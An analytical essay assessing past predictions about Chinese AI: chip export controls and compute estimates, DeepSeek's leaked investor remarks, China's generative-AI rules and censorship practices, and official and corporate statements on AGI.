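Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said in 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, found the claim technically plausible. LongCat uses an average of 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. At the usual approximation of six calculations per parameter per token, that takes about 10²⁵ calculations. Cunningham estimated that 50,000 chips like Huawei's older Ascend 910B could do that in about 33 days. Nobody outside Meituan can verify the account, and LongCat performs well below the best models.

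Eva_B's prediction that Beijing would spend less on its chip industry **failed**, although Chan gives no total for the spending. He describes a programme, comparable to the Manhattan Project, to make almost the whole chip supply chain Chinese, and says the American controls pushed chips to the top of the government's priorities. Nvidia held more than 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. Chinese companies' share rose to 41% in 2025.

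### The two countries' totals and largest clusters

Using customs records, Epoch estimates that since 2022, 72% of the computing power in the world's AI chips has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. ChinaTalk's estimate for China is similar, at 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of a world total of 20 million, excluding rented chips. Including them raises China's share to 14%.

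These are totals for whole countries, and a training run needs chips in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That was four times its capacity in June 2025, but only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch estimates these figures from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. The estimates don't include clusters that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be larger.

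In a transcript that began to circulate in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors at a 20 May meeting that the company has about 20,000 H-class equivalents, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders have. Huxiu published the text with a warning that it came from speech-recognition software, that the numbers might contain errors and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek paused a fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports about his comments. This suggests that there was a real leak, though it doesn't confirm any particular number.

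### How a lab with few chips stays close

Stanford HAI (2026) found that the world's AI computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the American total grew at that rate, it would take about 20 months to grow sevenfold, so a country with a seventh of it would be about 20 months behind in computing power. Similarly, a company with a tenth of its rivals' chips would be nearly two years behind. These estimates are rough, because totals don't show how many chips a lab uses for one model. But most tests in 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, so their developers must have made up for much of the shortage in other ways.

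One way was to build models that need less computation. LongCat uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training a dense model of the same size, which uses all of them, would have taken about 33 times as much computation. Chan lists other savings, including designs that skip most of the earlier text when processing each token and formats that store numbers with fewer digits. American labs use such methods too, but he thinks they are more central to Chinese research because Chinese labs have little choice.

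Following another developer may save a larger amount of computing power. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computation needed to develop a model. The rest is used to try out designs and data, train small test versions and carry out later stages of training. If the final run uses exactly a fifth, and a follower can skip half of the rest because others have published results or shown what works, the follower needs only 60% as much computing power as the leader. Distillation saves still more if the American accusations are right, though Chan argues that it doesn't fully explain Chinese progress.

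Eva_B predicted in a footnote that slow connections between chips would keep China from training models much larger than those of 2023. Measured by parameters, this prediction was wrong. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on the chips Eva_B had in mind, and LongCat is more than twice as large. But both models use less than a tenth of their parameters at a time, so the computation they required grew much less than their size.

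### Where the shortage shows

Liang says in the transcript that Chinese labs are behind because they lack resources, not talent. He adds that even the apparent difference in talent comes from a lack of chips, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments. He told the investors that computing power was his biggest constraint, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Liang has a reason to blame a lack of chips, since he is raising money for them, but DeepSeek's small supply makes his claim believable.

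The shortage also limits the size of the models DeepSeek can train. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports that Liang said the company has enough computing power only for models with around ten billion parameters. He presumably meant parameters used for each token, since V3 has far more in total. OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* (2026) reports his estimate that a model using 800 billion parameters for each token would require about 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or 200,000 Huawei 950s.

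That comparison probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. Cunningham found that four Huawei chips to one from Nvidia is a reasonable ratio for running a model, but estimated eight or ten to one for training. At that ratio, Liang's large model would need 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips, around a third of Huawei's output for 2026, and Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000.

Cunningham estimates that those 16,000 chips could in practice process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to V4 Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, but only 3 to 5 trillion if every request went to the larger V4 Pro. He puts demand at 3 to 10 trillion a day, excluding the free chatbot. On these chips alone, DeepSeek could probably meet that demand with V4 Flash but not with V4 Pro, its best model. OKDiario says the company was preparing to charge more at busy times.

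Training on Huawei chips also takes longer. Cunningham estimates that a cluster of 50,000 Huawei 950DT chips could do the main training run for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in five. An American lab could therefore fail and restart several times before the Huawei cluster finished one run.

Lack of money also helped keep China out. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even without export controls, they could not have afforded American-sized clusters. This supports Gwern's view that lifting the sanctions would not transform Chinese AI. But Gwern's other explanation, weak demand for advanced chips, doesn't fit 2026. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million chips, which they are unlikely to have done if Chinese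 customers didn't want them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s that year would have given Chinese buyers more computing power than China could produce for itself until at least 2028.

### Why a shortage says little about intent

A government that badly wants AGI but has no chips will train the same small models as a government that has no interest in AGI. Evidence of a chip shortage therefore can't show whether China wanted AGI. A shortage would be a reason to expect China to lose a race, but it doesn't support the conclusion some people drew from it, that China wasn't racing.

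People who defended the controls had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In ChinaTalk's *AI Competition*, from 2023, Greg Allen, a technology analyst in Washington, argued that the United States had to block the chips because Chinese leaders saw AI as a foundation of economic and military power. He cited a review of 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020, in which every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. The contracts show that the Chinese military wanted AI chips, but it could have wanted them for drones or simulations and had no interest in AGI. The newsletter also translated a popular Chinese technology writer who knew that China was short of chips but still wanted it to compete on AI: "The chip war cannot be rushed; the AI war cannot be delayed."

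Liang is a clearer case, since he says he puts AGI before profit and complains that he can't get enough chips. The smuggling and rented clusters also show that Chinese companies would go to some trouble to get computing power. At most, this is evidence that companies were racing, because a company can want chips for an ordinary chatbot.

How a government treats chips it can buy is better evidence of whether it is racing than its lack of chips it can't. Beijing discouraged companies from buying H200s that Washington had approved, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to reach AGI within a year or two above all else. But a government that expected a longer contest might also refuse the chips, to guarantee customers for Huawei. Nobody could have drawn either conclusion in 2023, when the only question was what the United States would allow.

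### Verdict on each link

The claim that frontier models need large clusters has held so far. DeepSeek came close to the lead with a small cluster, but no developer is known to have taken the lead with one.

The claim that China could not buy advanced chips was wrong. ChinaTalk estimates that about two-thirds of China's AI computing power comes from foreign suppliers, counting legal purchases, smuggling and rental. The weaker claim that Chinese companies could not get as many advanced chips as they wanted was right throughout.

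The claim that China could not make its own AI chips was **partly right**. Huawei makes hundreds of thousands of usable chips a year, but they are about four years behind Nvidia's in performance, and in 2026 many still depended on foreign memory.

Chinese labs have stayed within a year of the best models since 2024, so the claim that chip export controls left China unable to compete was wrong if competing means keeping that close. The claim has held if competing means taking the lead, though a lack of money may explain that as well as a lack of chips does.

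The prediction that the gap would widen **partly held**. The performance gap between Nvidia's best chip and Huawei's is expected to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. The gap between American and Chinese models' scores on Epoch's index grew during 2025, but the number of months by which Chinese models lag has shown no clear trend since R1. The rule against renting chips abroad took effect too recently to have affected any of these measurements.

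## Whether regulation and censorship held Chinese developers back

In 2023, China's own AI rules looked like a second reason, after the US chip controls, to expect the country to stay behind. Eva_B had predicted that Chinese companies would either keep their models weak or release a strong one that broke the censorship rules, in which case the government would shut it down.

Toner, Xiao and Ding expected Chinese companies to block more than others would, because they could face worse consequences for a mistake, but did not predict shutdowns. They compared the methods for controlling a model to sledgehammers, because blocking forbidden topics also blocks many harmless answers.

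Developers in 2023 could not reliably make a model avoid forbidden topics, and Chinese law soon made them responsible for its output. But Eva_B wrongly assumed that the government would insist on perfect control.

### The draft and the final rules

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI for comment. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated them. The final version, which took effect on 15 August, is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). These are the clauses that matter most here:

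| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Covers the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products | Exempts research, development and use that does not serve the mainland public |
| Truthfulness | Output must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
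| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Responsibility for output | The company counts as its producer | The company counts as its producer |

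A chatbot that gave the wrong date for a battle would have broken the draft rules, but the final version only requires developers to work to reduce such errors.

The clause on training data could have done more harm. A model like V3 is trained on trillions of tokens, and no company could fact-check that much text. Toner, Xiao and Ding had singled out this clause as a serious problem for developers, who collect most of their data from the web.

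The draft's Chinese wording left it unclear whether the rules covered research or only developers who served the public. The final text made clear that a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without following these rules.

The political demands hardly changed. A service must still uphold "Core Socialist Values" and not incite subversion or separatism. Ding's forecast **held**, since he had predicted that regulators would soften the draft but still make companies answer for political content.

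TAG Alliances (2023), a network of law firms, also found the final rules softer and friendlier to business. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the CAC played a less prominent role in the final rules. Six other agencies signed them, including the ministries for science and industry. Those ministries are supposed to promote technology as well as regulate it, which may help explain the changes.

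### How a company gets a chatbot approved

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to complete a "filing", which in practice requires the regulator's approval. According to SESEC, a technical document from early 2024 set the standard for the required security assessment. A more detailed national standard followed in November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and cloud companies owned by Alibaba and Huawei helped draft it, according to the translation in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

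The process works roughly like this:

1. **Screen the training data.** The company checks a sample from each source, such as a website, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff then read at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass.
2. **Write the test questions.** The company prepares at least 2,000 questions that might draw out any of 31 kinds of bad output, from calls to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and leaked trade secrets. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
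3. **Test the model.** At least 90% of the sampled output must contain none of the 31.
4. **File twice.** Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office.
5. **Launch and keep checking.** The company displays the model's name and filing number. It employs people to monitor the service and updates the test questions at least once a month.

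The 90% pass rate is one of the standard's main requirements, while the sizes of the question sets are presented as a reference method. If a company took one answer to each of 2,000 questions, 200 answers could contain forbidden material and the model would still pass. Eva_B had treated a single reference to the Tiananmen Square massacre as enough to bring a model down. The regulator instead accepted that models are unreliable and chose a tolerable error rate, although the company remains legally responsible for the errors.

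The 500 questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

Approval times vary, and according to ChinaTalk some companies waited several months. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's city government claimed to have cut the average to two months by guiding companies individually. The city was promoting itself as a centre of the digital economy at the time, so its figure may understate the wait.

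An app that uses somebody else's approved model needs only a simpler local registration. The official totals for both have risen quickly:

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the August figures from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the February figures from Digital Policy Alert (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year. The first row is the difference between them.

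ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures count services, not models or companies. They also leave out applications that failed and products that companies never tried to launch. But they do show that the government didn't use the system to keep generative AI from the public.

### From Ernie Bot to DeepSeek

Regulation delayed at least one major product. Baidu had a demonstration version of Ernie Bot in March 2023, but the regulator did not finish its rules until 10 July. Baidu then needed a licence before it could open the chatbot to everyone. ChinaTalk takes the delay as a sign that Beijing was willing to slow down AI to keep control of it.

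Eva_B also relied on the precedent of the government's crackdown on China's largest technology companies between 2020 and 2022. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation in a speech. Ma largely disappeared from public view, and in 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba, his other company, 18.2 billion yuan.

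The crackdown showed that the government would damage a valuable company to assert its authority, but it was weaker evidence of how it would treat powerful chatbots. One of Eva_B's readers thought Ma's speech mattered as much as Alibaba's power, and noted that the founders of equally large companies, such as Tencent, had been more deferential and stayed in favour.

Eva_B expected the government to shut down models like DeepSeek's R1, which was powerful, famous and open to anyone. Instead, Premier Li Qiang received DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, within weeks, and Xi Jinping included him in a meeting with entrepreneurs. DeepSeek was on the official list of filed services by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

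Official favour may not last. ChinaTalk points out that an earlier premier, Li Keqiang, praised Ma and invited him to meetings in 2013, seven years before the crackdown. But in late 2026, almost two years after R1, DeepSeek was still operating openly and had released stronger models.

### How developers censor a model

Censorship starts in training. The developer removes forbidden passages from the data, trains the model on examples of acceptable answers and refusals, and tests the result. The filtering and training shape the model's parameters, so their effects remain when someone downloads an open-weight model.

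The company adds a second layer when it runs the model as an online service. The standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly. Companies can use such keywords and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, to check what users type. They have to suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. These filters operate outside the model, so they can block an answer without making the model worse at anything else.

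People who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid the censorship filters on the developer's online service. They can also weaken the censorship trained into the model by training it further. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, published a version of R1 with much of the political censorship removed.

In 2025, NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models in the comparison. NIST asked about politically sensitive subjects, so the result does not show how often users would notice a political slant in everyday tasks, such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

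In the first version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek gave a rare measurement of how much safety training reduced a model's usefulness. On a test of short factual questions in Chinese, R1 scored 63.7%, below the 68.0% of V3, the model it was built from. DeepSeek blamed safety training, which had made R1 refuse some of the questions, and said that R1 would otherwise have scored above 70%, at least six percentage points higher. Political censorship explains only part of the reduction, because safety training also covers subjects such as violence and crime.

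The same finished version of R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. A developer can train a model to avoid discussing the events of 1989 without making it worse at mathematics. Toner, Xiao and Ding's sledgehammer comparison therefore applies better to factual questions in Chinese than to the skills that made R1 famous.

### The missing AI law and the rules that came instead

Beijing also spent years preparing a general AI law without passing one. The government's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans listed a draft as in preparation, according to Geopolitechs (2025), and Akin Gump expected the legislature to receive it in 2024 (*China's Legislative Plan for AI Law*, 2024). The 2025 plan omitted the draft and included only a commitment to advance legislation for AI's sound development. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that the law had not moved up the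 list of priorities.

The plan for 2026 was more ambitious, though still vague. Zhang (2026), in *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean*, called it the first confirmation that the government was drawing up a comprehensive law. But the plan mentioned AI only in its preface, not among the 14 bills due to go to the legislature, according to National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). In November an official at the state planning agency again promised to speed up the work, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), and China still had no national AI law.

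Narrower rules kept arriving in the meantime:

- **AI labels.** By late 2025 regulators were acting against companies that failed to add visible or hidden labels to AI-generated content, as Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) describes.
- **Cybersecurity.** The revised Cybersecurity Law, with new provisions on AI, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).
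- **Human-like chatbots.** Rules for services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026. By the end of October one such service had appeared in the CAC's filing notices as a separate category.

Enforcement also became broader. In July 2026 the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree reported that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content. At the end of August, filed services and registered apps totalled only 1,843, so most of the 14,000 were probably products outside the approval system rather than well-known chatbots.

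AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) expected this pattern to continue, with new AI provisions going into existing laws. Beijing kept regulating AI after DeepSeek's success, and the five-year plan calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments.

### Slower releases and slower research

The filing system controls when the public can use a service. The Interim Measures exempt work that stays inside the company, so a laboratory can train the model behind the service without approval and start on the next model while it waits for the service to be approved.

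A delay could still affect research indirectly, because a company that launches late earns less money and learns less from its users. The company may also look further behind than it is, since most estimates of the capability gap use release dates. A two-month wait would have been a small part of the 14 months that Chinese labs took to match GPT-4, but a quarter to a half of the four-to-eight-month lag measured in 2026.

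That probably overstates the effect. The Interim Measures do not mention publishing a model's parameters, so a developer may be able to release an open-weight model without waiting for approval of a chatbot. Updates also seem to cause little delay. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded 133 new filings but only one change to an existing filing, although companies update their models constantly. The standard calls for companies to repeat their own safety assessments after an important update.

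### What the rules cost companies

The rules are still a burden, and American developers face no comparable filing system. A Chinese company has to screen its data, maintain large sets of questions and keywords, and pay people to monitor the output. The standard also calls for consent before a company trains on personal information. This is easier for Alibaba than for a start-up with 20 employees. Counts of approved services also leave out the start-ups that moved abroad to escape regulation.

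It is less clear how strictly officials apply all the requirements. CSET doubts they can enforce the toughest ones, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The same rules also protect Chinese companies from competition. The Interim Measures allow the regulator to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules, and ChatGPT would break them by answering questions about Tiananmen. Eva_B had remarked that Ernie Bot might be good enough for a market where all its serious competitors were banned.

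China had more than 700 million users of generative AI, according to an official report in September 2026 covered in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国生成式AI用户突破7亿人 普及率超过五成* (2026). About three-quarters of them used it to answer questions, the use most likely to lead to forbidden subjects. Many companies sell to businesses, as Ding had thought they might, but they did not abandon public chatbots.

### Verdict on regulation

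Eva_B predicted that either Chinese models would stay weak or the government would shut down a strong one. This forecast failed, because R1 was strong and the government welcomed it. Eva_B correctly said that nobody could fully control a language model, but misread the April draft as a ban on powerful ones. The final rules and the 90% pass mark left room for a strong model that developers censored well enough to satisfy officials.

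The broader premise **partly held**. China did regulate chatbots more strictly than the United States, and its rules delayed Ernie Bot and made some models less useful on factual questions. There is little sign that the rules kept Chinese labs from building capable models. Their exact effect on the capability gap is **untestable**, because the same labs also had fewer chips and less money. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote only that the rules "could prove" a real impediment, a claim too cautious to be proven wrong.

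Eric Schmidt made the opposite claim in 2021, that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation", and it did worse. It **failed** even at the time, because China was already cracking down on technology companies.

The rules are also weaker evidence of Chinese caution towards AGI than some advocates of a pause hoped. They show that Beijing will delay a product to protect its political control. But none of the 31 risks in the standard is that a model might escape human control, and the exemption for research lets a laboratory train a more powerful model without asking the CAC.

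## What the Chinese government and Chinese companies said they wanted

The last of the four premises was that China's leaders were wary of uncontrolled AI or had other priorities. Both sides have quoted the same few Chinese documents. In most of these, the government promises to make China strong in AI, which few of the doubters denied. They disagree about whether the government also set out to reach AGI. The ambitions of company founders can't settle that, because founders don't speak for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who run the Communist Party.

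### One phrase, from 2017 to 2023

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), the most detailed case that Beijing wants AGI, traces the AGI goal to a line in this plan about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". But that was one research topic in a long plan. According to ChinaTalk, the government was then mainly interested in facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. It spent only about $300 million on its AI "megaproject", spread across dozens of small research projects.

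In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI. He called AI a lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition and urged scientists to explore its frontiers. The Jamestown Foundation reads the speech as a blueprint that presupposed AGI, though it acknowledges that Xi did not use the term.

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. This was the first time China's top leaders had used the phrase, which has two meanings. They may have meant AI as capable as people, which many in the field were discussing that spring, or only programs like ChatGPT.

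Later official texts fit the second reading better. Articles in the party press often explain what the leaders meant by a new phrase. A couple of months after the meeting, one in the People's Daily contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI, which it described as still at an early stage. The industry ministry then listed 通用人工智能 in a funding round alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. It wanted the projects to set up data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

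Some local officials were more ambitious. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In May 2023 the city promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, pay for research on large models and look for new paths to general AI (通用人工智能) through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui and Guangdong announced their own programmes. ChinaTalk notes that the details of these local plans mostly concerned health care, government services and self-driving cars.

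In 2023, some official funding in China went to research labelled AGI, but the sums were small and much of the research took approaches other than making language models bigger. Eva_B's longer claim, about scaling, is consistent with this, but the flat denial at the end of the essay is not.

### Caution before DeepSeek, and encouragement after it

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on reform at its Third Plenum, a meeting that traditionally deals with the economy. The resolution proposed, among other things, an "AI security oversight system". The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase covers rogue AI, hacking and political unrest. The resolution committed the government to supervising AI but did not commit it to slowing AI development.

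Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of science and technology, came closest to denying that China was racing. In January 2025 he said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk quotes the objection that he was trying to reassure Americans. His remark also didn't commit the government to anything that anyone could check. That month the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion-yuan programme to support AI.

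After DeepSeek released R1, Premier Li Qiang met Liang Wenfeng to discuss the government's annual work report. In the finished report, the government promised wide use of large models, and phones and computers with AI built in. It did not promise help in reaching AGI, which Liang may have asked for. Xi included Liang in his February meeting with entrepreneurs but gave the best seats to makers of hardware, such as Huawei, Xiaomi and the car company BYD. The meeting signaled to private companies that the crackdown on them was over, but Xi did not give them a mission to build AGI.

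At a second Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi came closer to describing a state-led race. He told the leadership to gain the advantage in AI through the "new whole-nation system", in which the state directs ministries, laboratories and companies towards a shared goal. But a fuller quotation in United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, shows that the goal was high-end chips and basic software. In the same sentence, Xi told officials to emphasise applications. The Jamestown Foundation thinks the speech tacitly endorsed the idea that China could attain AGI, but Xi did not say that.

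The expert who briefed the Politburo that day was Zheng Nanning, a professor who uses "AGI" to mean machines that can cope with their physical surroundings and with people, instead of only processing data. So the leaders had probably heard of AGI from someone who took it seriously.

The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 called for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, regards these figures as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts, rather than targets that will be enforced. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the plan made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, because the plan relies on agents and large models. That standard is too broad, since it would also count any American company that installs a customer-service agent as pursuing AGI.

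### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the government published its plan for 2026 to 2030. Five-year plans influence budgets, regulation and officials' careers, so their wording matters more than that of a speech. The plan says that China will encourage several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"). *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on LessWrong, points out that this last phrase takes up less than half a sentence of the 140-page document.

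The dispute over translation resumed. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the phrase the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The same Chinese words were used in 2017, so this can be right only if they meant something else then. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argued in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the words still meant "general-purpose" AI, describing what a tool can be used for rather than how human its intelligence is.

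Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, disagrees. The next sentence of the plan uses a different term, 通用大模型, for general-purpose large models, so the officials who wrote it seem to have meant two different things. The verb "explore" also supports Qian, because general-purpose chatbots had been around for years by 2026 and there was no need to explore paths towards them. The phrase probably does refer to something more advanced than current models, but the officials didn't necessarily mean AI that can do all cognitive work.

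Even on Qian's reading, the commitment to AGI is weak. In the plan, the government promised only to explore AGI, while it promised "extraordinary measures" and demanded "decisive breakthroughs" for chips and other technology that China buys from abroad. Premier Li's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, doesn't mention AGI.

Some other parts of the plan would suit a country preparing for a bigger effort. Paul Triolo, a China analyst who also contributed to DigiChina's forum, notes that the government will explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters, which a state-led race would need. But the government also wants to make computing cheaper for small companies and to build a national network that sends work to data centres with spare capacity, which spreads chips among many users.

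The plan also has more on safety than the one before it. According to AI Safety in China, it calls for managing risks throughout a system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The industry minister was more direct at a press conference that month, insisting that AI must remain under human control.

### Statements since July 2026

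Xi repeated the point about control on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Kurir's *Si Đinping prisustvovao otvaranju Svetske konferencije o veštačkoj inteligenciji 2026* (2026), he also called for open-source AI and more help for poorer countries, and criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security. He said that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country", in the translation used by The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The leader of a country that is behind in AI has good reasons to ask for openness, whatever he thinks of the risks.

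At the end of July 2026, the Politburo set its economic priorities for the rest of the year. They included the AI+ programme, better governance of AI, and breakthroughs in frontier technology in general, according to Global Times' *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence". Trump uses the term for AI in general, so Xi was accepting another country's vocabulary rather than announcing a plan to build machines smarter than people.

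Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and always keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said the United States would not let anyone regulate it globally. The American treasury secretary later said the two had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement.

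Tegmark's impression that Chinese leaders worried more than Western ones therefore fits what the two presidents said in public in 2026. But Xi did not offer to slow Chinese AI down in any of these statements. He asked for control over AI, which a government can want while still wanting the technology as soon as possible.

In early December the industry ministry reported on the AI+ programme. More than 30% of large industrial companies were using AI, and the core AI industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* (2026). If the ministry still counts the same companies, China has passed the 2017 plan's target for 2030 four years early, which supports Lovely's view that the target was modest. The ministry also planned research in areas including chips, brain-inspired AI and world models,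 programs that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action.

### The founders

Chinese founders have been much less guarded than officials. The table gives the date by which each statement was public, which is sometimes later than when the person made it. The early 2025 entries come from ChinaTalk and the 2026 entries from Qian.

| Who | Position on AGI | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | "Our destination is AGI" | 2024 |
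| Tang Jie, Zhipu AI | Plans for AGI based on large models and aims to lead the world | Early 2025 |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | AGI is the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years | Early 2025 |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Compares the road to AGI to the Long March | Early 2025 |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | AGI is the company's ultimate goal | February 2025 |
| Robin Li, Baidu | The best current AI is far from AGI, and nobody knows how to get there | Early 2025 |
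| Ren Zhengfei, Huawei | China uses AI for practical problems, while Americans pursue AGI | 2026 |
| Gong Ke, head of a state-linked AI strategy institute | Bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than chasing AGI | 2026 |

Liang said in Chinese interviews in 2023 and 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI. Anyone who could read Chinese could have known this when Gwern wrote in November 2024 that Chinese companies lacked ambition. Alibaba adopted AGI as a goal after R1, and by September 2025 Wu was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

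Wu's explanation was commercial. He expected AGI to do more than 80% of what people can do, and pointed out that wages make up about half of the world's economic output. Zhang Peng of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) talked about AGI shortly before his company went public. Founders in both countries have reasons to exaggerate, since promising AGI can raise more money than promising a better chatbot.

Investors were more sceptical about AGI. In 2024 Allen Zhu, a well-known Chinese venture capitalist, called believers in AGI "delusional", but in February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe". A ChinaTalk reader who had taken part in unofficial talks between Chinese and foreign AI experts told the publication that he had met more sceptics than believers.

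### A different idea of AGI

Many of these people mean something different from what Americans mean. At the leading American companies, Qian writes, the most popular theory is that AI will learn to do AI research and then improve itself faster and faster. Many Chinese scientists think that intelligence needs contact with the physical world. Zhang Peng describes a loop in which a model perceives its surroundings, predicts what will happen, acts through a robot's hands and feet, and learns from the result. Zhang Bo, a senior AI scientist at Tsinghua University, thinks AI will deal first with people, then with virtual worlds and finally with the physical world.

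A loop that runs through factories and robots is slower than one that runs through software. It would also favour China, which has plenty of factories and too few chips. Qian suspects that the chip shortage helped make the theory attractive.

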